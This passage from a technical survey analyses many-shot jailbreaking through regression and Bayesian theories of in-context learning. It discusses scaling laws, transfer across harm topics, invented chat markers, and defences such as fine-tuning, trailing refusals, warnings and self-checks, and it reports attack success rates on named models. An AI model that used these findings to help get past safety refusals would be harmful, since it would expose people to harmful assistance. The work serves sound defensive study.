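A large $K$ would allow a higher exponent, because the power law would then describe only the part above $K$. But with an exponent of 1, seven eighths of the total fall after the first demonstration would occur by the eighth. On logarithmic axes, the curve would bend sharply and then flatten, whereas the published curves are nearly straight.

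The yes-or-no personality questions differ in that some of their exponents may be above 1. Across the five models, the plotted values cover several powers of ten as the number of demonstrations increases 64-fold, while an exponent of 1 would account for less than two powers of ten.

Correlation between demonstrations does not obviously explain the low exponents. In Letey and colleagues' formula, correlation reduces the effective number of demonstrations by a fixed factor, which changes the intercept but not the exponent. However, the formula may not hold for a prompt made entirely of similar harmful exchanges.

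The regression model therefore correctly predicts that harmful answers become more likely with more demonstrations, but it gets the exponent wrong, at least for long answers. A single number also represents a long answer poorly, because much of the answer's improbability comes from its choice of words, which demonstrations of compliance do little to predict.

### Demonstrations on a different topic

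An attacker may have no examples of the harm they want. Anil and colleagues tested this case by asking for help with deception after demonstrations on other subjects. The attack failed when all the demonstrations concerned discrimination, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception itself. Most of the other categories they tested followed the same pattern.

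Linear regression offers a simple reason for the failure. A demonstration whose input is orthogonal to the query has a score of zero, so it has no effect on the one-step answer, whatever its label. In the worked example, where the query is $(2, 1)$, this applies to a demonstration with input $(1, -2)$. Further gradient steps do not help if all the inputs are orthogonal to the query, because each step only adds a linear combination of those inputs to the fitted vector.

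Orthogonality alone cannot explain why the diverse prompt succeeds. If deception were orthogonal to every other topic, a mixture of those topics would not help either, so the topics must have something in common.

Suppose each request is a vector with two perpendicular parts. One part is shared by all harmful requests and has squared length ½, and the other is specific to the request's topic and has squared length 1. The label is 1 for compliance, and the model's weights start at 0. One gradient step of size 2/3 fits demonstrations on a single topic exactly and predicts 1/3 for a request on a new topic. Adding more topics to the demonstrations leaves that prediction at 1/3, because every demonstration has the same overlap with the new request.

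Fitting the demonstrations completely, by taking many gradient steps, gives a different result. With $m$ topics in the prompt, the answer for the new topic is

$$\frac{m}{m+2}$$

which is 1/3 for one topic, 0.6 for three and 0.8 for eight. When the topics vary, only the shared part can account for all the labels, so the fit relies on it more, and the shared part is what carries over to the new request.

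Anil and colleagues' result therefore looks more like repeated correction than like the single similarity-weighted vote in Gao and Gao's circuit. However, a one-step model could also explain it. In such a model, a mixed prompt has the average effect of the corresponding single-topic prompts, so if discrimination happened to be unusually far from deception, a mixture would do better without any correction. Testing each topic on its own, with the same total number of demonstrations, would distinguish these explanations. If every single-topic prompt failed and the mixture succeeded, averaging could not explain the result.

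Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow demonstrations can produce broad misalignment. A shared component allows for this, since demonstrations on even one topic move the answer a third of the way in the example. But the theory cannot predict how large that component is in a language model.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues also found that diverse demonstrations were more effective. In their text attack, eight demonstrations from one category of harm raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 11% to 26%, and eight from different categories raised it to 42%. Some of this gain may not be transfer between topics, because using more categories also makes it more likely that one of them matches the request.

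### The Bayesian account

A regression model fits a rule to the demonstrations. A Bayesian learner instead starts with a set of possible tasks and uses the demonstrations to infer which one applies. For a chat model, one task might be "be an assistant that refuses harmful requests" and another "be an assistant that answers anything". The model learns both in pretraining, and safety training makes the second unlikely without erasing it.

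Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a curve. Let $\rho_m$ be the probability of task $m$ before any demonstrations, and $P_m$ the probability that task $m$ gives to a demonstration of the kind in the prompt. After $n$ such demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives task $m$ the probability

$$p(m \mid n) = \frac{\rho_m P_m^{\,n}}{\sum_j \rho_j P_j^{\,n}}$$

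The probability of one more example of the same kind is the average of the $P_m$, weighted by these probabilities:

$$p(\text{next} \mid n) = \sum_m P_m\, p(m \mid n) = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n}}$$

The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical. Real ones differ in length and informativeness, so Arora and colleagues multiply $n$ in both exponents by a fitted number $\kappa$, which measures how much a model learns from each demonstration.

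In an example with two tasks, the harmful task has a starting probability of 0.001 and gives harmful answers a probability of 0.9. The refusing task gives them a probability of 0.01, and $\kappa$ is 0.05.

| Demonstrations | Probability of the harmful task | Probability of a harmful answer | Negative log of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.52 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.36 |
| 20 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 2.48 |
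| 30 | 46% | 42% | 0.87 |
| 40 | 89% | 80% | 0.22 |
| 60 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.11 |

Harmful answers barely increase with five demonstrations, but sixty produce almost the full increase, much as in the results for Claude 2.0. Each demonstration adds the same amount, about 0.22, to the log-odds of the harmful task, but this has little visible effect on the answers until the two tasks are about equally likely.

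The end of the curve also doesn't look like a power law. Between 40 and 60 demonstrations, the gap between the last column and its final value of 0.105 shrinks by a factor of more than 80, whereas under a $1/n$ law it would shrink by a third.

This account is also consistent with the results on topic mismatch. Demonstrations about discrimination fit an assistant that answers anything and one that answers harmful questions only about discrimination equally well, while varied demonstrations favour the first. However, as with the shared component in regression, one has to choose which tasks are on the list before the account predicts anything.

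### Which curve fits best?

Arora and colleagues compared their law with three others, first on small transformers trained on synthetic text and then on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The table gives each law's typical error as a fraction of the average measured probability. To test extrapolation, they fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and tested it on the rest.

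| Law | Formula | Synthetic, whole curve | Synthetic, extrapolation | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | $Cn^{-\alpha} + K$ | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power | $C(1 + n/n_c)^{-\alpha} + K$ | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | $C/(1 + (n/n_c)^{-\alpha}) + K$ | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian | as above, with $\kappa$ | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |

The Bayesian law is best only at extrapolation, where its error is about a fifth lower than the power law's. Extrapolation is the harder test, but the synthetic data favoured the Bayesian law. The text came from five hidden sources and each test prompt used only one, and identifying that source is exactly the problem the law describes.

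The result also depends on how the law is simplified for fitting. The full law has a separate probability for every pair of tasks, and Arora and colleagues reduced their number by forcing some to be equal. The extrapolation error was 0.0603 with a different set of equalities, barely better than the power law's, and 0.1820 with none, the worst of all. The advantage is therefore specific to one simplified version of the law and does not extend to Bayesian updating in general.

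Most of the differences on the language models were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues accept that other laws fit equally well, and they do not claim to show that language models are Bayesian learners.

They go too far in arguing that the toy model behind the $1/n$ prediction must be wrong because laws that level off at both ends of the curve fit real models better. The toy model's formula is an approximation for long prompts and has little bearing on short ones. Anil and colleagues themselves proposed the bounded power law for short prompts, but acknowledged that it might fit better only because it has an extra parameter.

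### Evidence that adds up too slowly

Strict Bayesian updating has a property that researchers can check. If the demonstrations are independent given the task, each one adds the same amount to the log-odds, on average. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports that the amount shrinks as the prompt grows. The study used yes-or-no questions about personality, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and up to 128 demonstrations, and fitted the log-odds of the answer that matched the personality with

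$$b + g N^{s} + a m$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $s$ is less than 1. The last term comes from steering, which means adding a multiple $m$ of a chosen direction to the model's activations.

This formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data. Steering moved the whole curve left or right, as a change in the starting probability of a task would. This is better evidence than a fit to a single curve because it involves an intervention. However, the researchers held out steering strengths but not longer prompts, so the correlation does not show that the formula can extrapolate to them. They also added the exponent $s$ because earlier studies had found power laws, and it does not follow from Bayes' rule.

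The results of Zhang, Mistry and colleagues have a similar shape. Their theory has two modes, safe and harmful, and each harmful demonstration adds a constant amount to the log-odds of the harmful mode. In their attack with images on GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 15.8% with no demonstrations to 33.6% with four, 44.5% with eight and 52.2% with twelve. In log-odds, the first four demonstrations added 1.0, the next four 0.46 and the last four 0.31. The theory can fit this decline if the model often refuses even in the harmful mode, so that the success rate levels off well below 100%. But Zhang, Mistry and colleagues test only whether success rises with the number of demonstrations, which nearly every theory predicts.

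The theory explains the benefit of diversity by subtracting a penalty for every pair of similar demonstrations. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of demonstrations, so with a constant penalty per pair, adding similar demonstrations would eventually weaken the attack. This contradicts the rest of the theory, which predicts a steady rise in harmful answers.

They also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B by grouping its activations under different prompts. Two groups described the data better than one, three or four. The theory predicts this, but activations recorded during refusals and during harmful answers would probably form two groups under any theory.

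### Can a long enough prompt elicit anything?

The Bayesian account has an alarming consequence. If each harmful sentence in a prompt adds a fixed amount of evidence, enough of them will outweigh any starting probability above zero. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, made this argument precise in work that first appeared in 2023. They write a model's distribution over text as a mixture

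$$P = \rho\, P_- + (1-\rho)\, P_+$$

of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$. They assume that each new sentence drawn from $P_-$ favours $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than $\beta$ in expected log-odds, however long the text already is. The slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* state the result for a prompt of $n$ sentences as

$$\text{share of good answers} < \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta n - \log(1/\rho)}}$$

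The bound falls to one half when $n = \log(1/\rho)/\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the bad component has a weight of one in a million, this takes a prompt of about 28 sentences. If the weight is a million times smaller, at one in a trillion, the prompt only has to be twice as long, at about 55 sentences.

The abstract says that, within the limits of the framework, the result covers "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". Those limits exclude a model that gives a harmful answer at random 1% of the time, whatever came before, because it has no component that keeps behaving badly over a long text. Such a model has a finite probability of behaving badly, but no prompt can raise that probability.

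Only experiments can show whether a language model resembles this imaginary one or the mixture. Many-shot jailbreaking shows that some models resembled the mixture over hundreds of demonstrations. It does not show that every behaviour of every model works this way, or that developers cannot train a model to respond to a long run of harmful exchanges by refusing.

The slower accumulation of evidence in Llama would not by itself prevent harmful answers. Wolf and colleagues note that their assumption can be relaxed so that $\beta$ shrinks as a power of the prompt's length. Evidence that grows as $N^s$ still has no upper limit, although the prompt may have to be much longer.

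### Do language models update consistently?

Bayesian learners must also satisfy consistency conditions unrelated to the shape of a curve. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested one of these, the martingale property, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). For example, suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and gives the next flip a certain probability of heads. If the model generates 25 more flips itself before predicting, that probability should stay the same on average over many repetitions, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin.

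Most of the models passed on coin flips with short continuations, though GPT-4 was the main exception. They failed more often when they generated 100 flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms. Falck and colleagues also estimated how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank as the number of flips grew. It shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule allows in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

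They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization*, accept that transformers violate the martingale property but report that transformers perform optimally by information-theoretic measures. As the title suggests, a model could be close to Bayesian on average while departing from Bayes' rule on particular prompts.

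The failures rule out exact Bayesian updating on these tasks, but the datasets were small and artificial, and a scaling law for jailbreaks requires only approximate updating between a few tasks. Sensitivity to the order of examples does not help to choose between Bayesian updating and gradient descent, because it is evidence against the exact form of both. Exact Bayesian updating would ignore the order of independent examples, since that order carries no information.

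### What the shape of a curve can settle

A curve averaged over many requests can have a different shape from the curve for each request. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows this for attacks that repeat the same request many times instead of adding demonstrations. For each request, the negative log of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the negative log of the average success rate followed a power law. The power law came from a small number of requests on which success was very rare. Llama 3 8B had no such tail of difficult requests, and its average did not follow a power law.

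The same could happen with demonstrations. Suppose the negative log-probability for each request falls as $e^{-rn}$, at a rate $r$ that differs between requests, and that slow rates are common enough for their density near zero to be proportional to $r^{\alpha-1}$. The average is then proportional to

$$\int_0^\infty r^{\alpha-1} e^{-rn}\,dr = \Gamma(\alpha)\, n^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma(\alpha)$ is a constant. This is a power law with exponent $\alpha$, although no single request follows one. A Bayesian learner choosing between two tasks has exponential curves of this kind at the end of its learning, so Anil and colleagues' power laws do not count against it. An exponent of 0.08 might likewise reflect the mix of requests and not how a model learns from any one of them. Publishing the curves for individual requests would remove this ambiguity.

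Bayesian inference and regression also differ less than the competing formulas suggest. Ridge regression, the best method for Gaussian rules with noisy labels, is itself a form of Bayesian inference. Its error falls as $1/n$ because the possible rules form a continuous range, and nearby rules are hard to tell apart. Arora and colleagues' law ends in an exponential because it assumes a short list of possibilities. The shape of a curve may therefore be better evidence of the range of possibilities open to a model than of the algorithm it runs.

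Mixed prompts offer a better test. If a share $r$ of $k$ demonstrations is harmful, and each harmful or harmless one shifts the log-odds by $a$ or $-b$, the two-mode theory gives

$$L_0 + k\,\big(ra - (1-r)b\big)$$

When the share of harmful demonstrations is above $b/(a+b)$, lengthening the prompt without changing the mixture pushes the model all the way into the harmful mode, but below that share it makes the model safer. A model that averages its demonstrations would instead settle at an intermediate level set by the mixture. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues varied the mixture but always used eight demonstrations. Their image attack succeeded on 16.6% of requests to GPT-5.4 with two harmful demonstrations, almost the same as with none, and on 44.5% when all eight were harmful. Both theories are consistent with these results, but they make different predictions for the same mixtures in prompts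 of 80 or 800 demonstrations.

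## What safety training and warnings change

Safety training can protect a model against harmful demonstrations by strengthening the tendency to refuse that it has before seeing any demonstrations, or by reducing the effect of each one.

To compare them in the regression model, let a single number $v$ decide what the learner does. It complies when $v$ is positive and refuses when $v$ is negative. Safety training has left $v$ at $-a$, and every harmful demonstration has the label 1. Ridge regression that shrinks towards this starting guess, and not towards zero, minimises

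$$\sum_{i=1}^n (v-1)^2 + \lambda\,(v+a)^2 \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad v_n = \frac{n-\lambda a}{n+\lambda}$$

The starting guess has the same weight as $\lambda$ demonstrations, and the learner starts to comply after $\lambda a$ demonstrations. The table shows $v_n$ for a learner with $\lambda = 5$ and $a = 2$, and for the same learner after three kinds of further safety training.

| Demonstrations | No further training | Starting guess moved to −10 | Each demonstration counts a tenth | Harmful demonstrations ignored |
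|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −10 | −2 | −2 |
| 10 | 0 | −2.7 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0 | −2 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86 | −2 |

Moving the starting guess makes the attack five times longer, and cutting the weight of each demonstration to a tenth makes it ten times longer, but neither stops it. The attack fails only if the harmful demonstrations have no effect or their total effect has a limit.

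A learner that takes only one gradient step can move only so far, however many demonstrations the prompt contains, as in the earlier calculation for flipped labels. With a step size of 4/7, a learner that starts at −2 gets no further than −0.29 and still refuses. The prediction that enough demonstrations undo safety training therefore applies only to learners that fit long prompts completely. The Bayesian law also describes a learner of this kind, because even a much lower prior probability of the harmful task only increases the number of demonstrations the attack needs.

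### Reading the intercept and the exponent

Researchers can't observe $a$ or $\lambda$ in a language model, so they fit the power law $Cn^{-\alpha}$ to the negative log-probability of a harmful answer. If the curve has no floor, it reaches a given level $T$ after

$$n = \Big(\frac{C}{T}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

demonstrations. Doubling the intercept $C$ doubles this number when the exponent is 1, but multiplies it by about 1,000 when the exponent is 0.1. A higher intercept can therefore be a serious obstacle in practice. Halving the exponent squares the number.

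Anil and colleagues interpret the intercept as the chance of success without demonstrations and the exponent as the speed of in-context learning. In the ridge learner, though, the gap between $v_n$ and the demonstrations' label is $\lambda(1+a)/(n+\lambda)$, or roughly $\lambda(1+a)/n$ in a long prompt, so the starting guess and the weight of each demonstration both affect the intercept, and neither changes the exponent, which stays at 1. An unchanged exponent suggests that enough demonstrations will eventually determine the model's answer, but it does not show that training left the model's way of learning unchanged. A limit on the total update would raise the floor, which is the constant $K$ in the full power law.

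### Training on the attack in 2024

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during ordinary safety training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding them). Both methods raised the intercept without lowering the exponent. The researchers found no significant change in $K$.

They then trained models on examples of the attack. In the supervised training data, the demonstrations included both harmless and harmful questions and answers, but the final answer was always harmless. Training prompts had up to 10 demonstrations and test prompts up to 30. After training, harmful answers were much less likely when the prompt had no demonstrations, but adding demonstrations still raised their probability about as fast as before. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 gave the same result. Softmax temperature,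 which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible words, explained only a small part of the higher intercept.

After enough supervised training, by contrast, adding more harmless demonstrations no longer made a harmless answer more likely. Regression explains this because a learner whose starting guess already matches the demonstrations has no error left to correct. If training had moved only the starting guess, we would expect both the flat curve for harmless prompts and the falling curve for harmful ones.

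Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for models with a limited prompt length, but they worry that an attacker can lower it again by combining many-shot jailbreaking with another jailbreak.

### A lower prior with learning intact

Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by fitting their Bayesian law to the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The Instruct model had a lower prior probability of harmful behaviour, both on harmful requests and on three sets of questions about personality. But with enough demonstrations, the fitted probability of the harmful task approached its maximum in both models. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior but not the model's ability to learn the behaviour in context.

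This conclusion follows partly from the law itself. If the harmful task predicts the demonstrations better than the other tasks do, the formula must eventually give it nearly all the probability. The result is informative because this happened within the length of a real prompt. The evidence would be stronger if the law had clearly fitted language models better than competing laws, but it did not.

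The amount and type of training also seem to matter. After pretraining small transformers, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned them to favour one of their five text sources. Small amounts of fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before their prior shifted. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, changed more than the prior. It lowered the probabilities that the models gave to typical text from every source, including the favoured one. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with pretraining, to change what a model knows about a task.

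### Training that flattened the curve

Safety training did flatten the curve in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025). Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 study. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer. Others were ordinary conversations and number sequences that the model had to continue, included to preserve in-context learning.

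Half of the attacks used the chat format's standard markers for the user's and assistant's turns. The rest used invented markers, because a company hosting a model can strip the standard ones from a user's text, forcing an attacker to replace them. The table gives the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes for each doubling of the number of demonstrations. A negative slope means that harmful answers become more likely as the number of demonstrations grows.

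| Test set | Original model, invented markers | Fine-tuned, invented markers | Fine-tuned, standard markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, source used in training | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 |
| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Insults, source used in training | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

On three of the four test sets, more demonstrations no longer helped the attacker, and sometimes made a harmful answer slightly less likely. In the longest attacks, which used 48 demonstrations on most test sets, fine-tuning almost eliminated harmful answers.

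On the first test set, fine-tuning reduced the slope but did not remove it. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers to those questions would begin to appear at around 256 demonstrations. The theory's prediction may therefore still hold for them, but only after more demonstrations.

They attribute the difference from the 2024 result to the invented markers in their training data. Without those markers, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts could also explain the difference. Their training attacks had up to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers or 65 of insults, and their test attacks had at most 48. Anil and colleagues trained on 10 demonstrations and tested on 30. The newer result shows that a model can learn to resist prompts of lengths covered in training, while the older one tested whether resistance extends to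 longer prompts. Training on short adversarial suffixes did protect models against longer ones, so whether resistance extends to longer prompts may depend on the type of attack. A direct test would train a model on prompts with 10 demonstrations and invented markers, then attack it with several hundred demonstrations.

The fine-tuned model kept its general ability to learn from demonstrations. When the prompt taught it only by example to label digits as even or odd, it did as well as the original model with up to 64 demonstrations. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. But its answers in long, ordinary conversations were somewhat worse. One judge model rated the original's answers better in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's better in 22%.

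The regression model can represent this selective resistance. In linear attention, each demonstration's influence depends on the score $x_i^\top W x_q$. If harmful requests share a direction, training could set the part of $W$ for that direction to zero and leave the rest unchanged. Harmful demonstrations would then have no effect through the shared direction, as in the last column of the first table. A negative value would make them strengthen refusal. But this description was fitted after the result, and nobody has looked for such a change in the fine-tuned Llama. The result still rules out the claim that safety training can only move the starting point.

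### How newer models resist many-shot attacks

A developer's system card, the report on tests of a new model, usually gives a success rate rather than a curve, so readers cannot tell from it whether additional demonstrations still help an attacker. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model acted on requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time under many-shot attack, almost exactly the same rate as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones, but it shows that the problem persisted for at least a year after the 2024 paper. OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-5.2 also produces a rate; it inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests and measures how often the answers are safe.

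Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of demonstrations in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, success rose with the length of the attack but reached only 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 demonstrations. This looks like a higher intercept with some slope remaining. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also fairly resistant, with attacks succeeding about 10% of the time. Gradually escalating conversations worked far better on both, succeeding on 46–100% of requests. GPT-5.4 remained vulnerable to many-shot attacks with altered images.

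The same study compared MTSA and MUSE, two methods that train models on multi-turn attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MTSA reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE reduced it to 25.0%. MUSE also raised the model's refusal rate for harmless requests on one test from 9% to 28%. Success rates at a single prompt length are not enough to tell whether either method changed the slope, so the clearest evidence of a flattened curve is still the experiment on Llama with at most 48 demonstrations.

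### Refusals before and after the request

A defender who can't retrain a model can still add refusals to the prompt. Anil and colleagues put 20 harmful questions, each answered with a refusal, before an attack of 205 demonstrations. The attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. Regression predicts a small effect, because the refusals were 9% of the demonstrations. If refusals are labelled −1 and compliant answers 1, the average label falls from 1 to 0.82. In the Bayesian account, each refusal might cancel one harmful demonstration, which would leave 185.

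Chen and colleagues' method, SafeEnd, instead adds a single refused request *after* the one the model has to answer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its effect depended almost entirely on this placement.

| Position of the refused request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful demonstrations | 58.0% |
| Among them | 42.5% |
| After the final request | 4.2% |

Attack success stayed low up to 256 demonstrations, while the model answered ordinary questions almost as well as before and refused only slightly more harmless requests. The paper is inconsistent about whether the undefended figure is for 32 or 64 demonstrations. The attacks were not designed to evade this defence, so its strength against an attacker who expects it is unknown.

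Chen and colleagues present SafeEnd as an application of the optimization view. In their account, harmful demonstrations fine-tune the model during the forward pass, and the refusal supplies a gradient step in the opposite direction. If that were right, SafeEnd would be a good example of a theory leading to a defence. But their proof begins by defining the model's activations after $N$ demonstrations as those of a model with weights

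$$\theta - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \nabla_\theta L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on demonstration $i$. This assumes what they set out to prove. The division by $N$ also means that many similar demonstrations produce no larger an update than a few, so the formula doesn't explain why longer attacks are stronger.

As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 16, the activations for a fixed harmful request moved steadily from a region typical of harmful requests to one typical of harmless requests. A model could produce this movement either by averaging the demonstrations or by updating a probability.

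The effect of position is harder to reconcile with their explanation, because a sum of gradients does not depend on order. They suggest that one refusal produces an unusually large gradient, but then the refusal should also work at the start of the prompt. Llama also has a causal mask, so a refusal placed after a request cannot change the activations at the request itself, only those computed later, when the model begins its answer. Late examples also worked better in Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak tests, though not in their tests on film reviews, so recent text may have more influence than earlier text in some attacks.

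### Why a warning can outweigh 205 demonstrations

Anil and colleagues also added a paragraph before the attack to warn Claude 2.0 that the coming question might be a trick and that it could refuse, and a shorter reminder after the attack. With 205 demonstrations, these warnings reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The rate with warnings was also consistently low in shorter attacks.

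The regression model doesn't include warnings, but one could try to represent a warning as an additional demonstration with the label −1. As one of 206 demonstrations, it would lower the average label by less than 0.01. To cancel the other 205, it would need as much weight as all of them combined, and the theory doesn't explain why a single sentence would have that much.

A warning could also move the starting guess. That would work for a while, but the theory does not predict how far a given sentence moves the guess, so any success rate would be compatible with it. The most natural reading is that a warning changes how the model uses the rest of the prompt. In the linear layer, the matrix $W$ determines how the prompt is used, and $W$ is the same for every prompt, so a warning cannot change it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text in which one sentence is an instruction about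 how to treat another, and instruction tuning adds more. The regression model has had no such training, and the theory does not include instructions, so it cannot account for their effect.

The comparison between refusals and warnings changed both the type of text and its position. The refusals came only before the attack, while the warning came before and after it. Since Chen and colleagues found that a refusal works well only at the end, the final reminder may account for much of the warning's effect. Testing a warning only at the start and 20 refusals only at the end would separate the two effects. Anil and colleagues left the warning's effect on ordinary use for future work.

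Standing instructions may help in other long conversations. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that, in tests on suicide and self-harm, 58% of multi-turn conversations were rated appropriate without a system prompt (a developer's instructions at the start) and 78% with Claude.ai's system prompt. The margins of error are 14 and 12 points, so the two ranges overlap.

### Learning from rated answers

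*A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the regression theory to prompts that also contain judgements of earlier answers. Each prompt has one query, several answers of varying quality and a score (the reward) for each answer. It never contains the right answer, so the transformer has to work out from the scores which answers to move towards.

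With two answers, the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences that developers also use in safety training. Let $p$ be the current answer to the query, $y_1$ the answer with the higher reward and $y_2$ the other. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{-\lVert p-y_1\rVert^2}}{e^{-\lVert p-y_1\rVert^2}+e^{-\lVert p-y_2\rVert^2}}$$

For a query of length 1, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the answer to

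$$p' = p + 2\eta\,(y_1 - \beta_1 y_1 - \beta_2 y_2)$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the two terms in the denominator, scaled to add up to one. The step moves the answer towards the better one and away from a weighted average of both. If $p$ is 2, the better answer is 3 and the worse one is 1, the weights are equal, and a step of size 1/4 gives 2.5.

Two softmax heads can carry out this step. One attends to the token with the highest reward, and the other computes the average. For a ranking of $N$ answers, Wang and colleagues stack $N-1$ blocks with three heads each. Each block handles the best remaining answer, and its MLP then hides that answer from the next block. Linear attention can't easily select the highest reward, so this construction needs parts of a transformer that the simplest theory leaves out.

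As with the stacked linear layers, the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Lowering the loss also doesn't always bring the answer closer to the truth. In the example, the loss is $\log(1+e^{8-4p})$, which keeps falling as $p$ grows, so an answer of 10 scores better than an answer of 3. The learner can work out which way to move from knowing that 3 is better than 1, but not where to stop.

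Small transformers trained on such prompts learned to use the rewards, and random errors in the rewards made their answers worse. Removing the softmax or the MLPs prevented them from learning the task properly. Three heads worked much better than one, and more than three did not help significantly, which is consistent with the construction. The results for depth match it less exactly, because additional layers helped little beyond 15, while the construction needs 19 blocks to rank 20 answers.

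Wang and colleagues had a language model answer a request, judge its own answer and then answer again. The table gives attack success rates for Vicuna-7B. GCG is the suffix search from the earlier experiments, and AutoDAN produces more readable jailbreaks.

| Defence | GCG, suffix made for each request | GCG, transferred suffix | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 91% |
| Safety reminder | 94% | 59% | 88% |
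| Refusal demonstrations | 4% | 17% | 86% |
| Self-check | 1% | 0% | 29% |

Refusal demonstrations worked much better against GCG than against the 205 harmful demonstrations. This fits the regression models, since a GCG suffix contains no harmful demonstrations to outweigh the refusals. The reminder did little for Vicuna, so written instructions do not always work better than examples. On Llama-2-7B-chat, all three defences reduced the success rate of every attack to zero. Wang and colleagues did not test many-shot attacks.

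The self-check also reduced social bias in most categories, and it helped more in categories where the model judged its answers more accurately. The theory predicts that better judgements lead to better corrections, but most people would expect that without the theory. Criticism in words worked significantly better than numerical scores. This more specific result goes against the theory, in which rewards are numbers.

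The construction also fits the jailbreak test badly. The prompt in that test contains only one answer and one judgement, so there are no two rated answers to compare. The theory therefore uses the model's initial guess as the second answer and assigns it the lowest reward in the prompt. The gradient step would then move the new answer towards the one that the model had just judged harmful. Vicuna did the opposite in most cases, probably because it could recognise a harmful answer when asked to check one, and the request for a new answer allowed it to refuse.

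## Whether deeper and larger models resist misleading context better

If size alone made models harder to mislead, developers would have less need for special training and warnings. Two theorems about the regression model predict such an improvement, one from adding layers and the other from enlarging attention heads, but tests on language models have given mixed results.

### True statements that change an answer

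*Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) describes context hijacking, a way to mislead a language model with true statements. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but answers "Chicago" if the prompt first mentions that the tower is not in Chicago. Context hijacking also worked on Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B, and repeating the misleading sentence up to five times made it work more often.

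*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts how many times a prompt must repeat a misleading sentence before a model changes its answer. In one example, the prompt repeats that Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball, then asks for his best sport. The 12-layer version of GPT-2 switched from tennis to basketball after two repetitions, the 24-layer version after eight and the 36-layer version after eleven.

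The same trend appeared on four sets of 300 to 700 facts, about languages, countries, sports and cities, in versions of GPT-2 with up to 48 layers. The averages leave out every case in which the answer had not changed by the time the prompt was full. This understates the advantage of the deeper models if their answers more often stayed the same to the end, but it also means the averages for different models cover different facts.

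### A correct label near the boundary

Li and colleagues explain the trend with a classification version of the regression model. The label of an input $x$ is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of $w \cdot x$. The hidden vectors $w$ vary around an average direction, so a trained model can often answer correctly without any demonstrations. Its prior knowledge of that direction represents GPT-2's stored knowledge that Nadal plays tennis.

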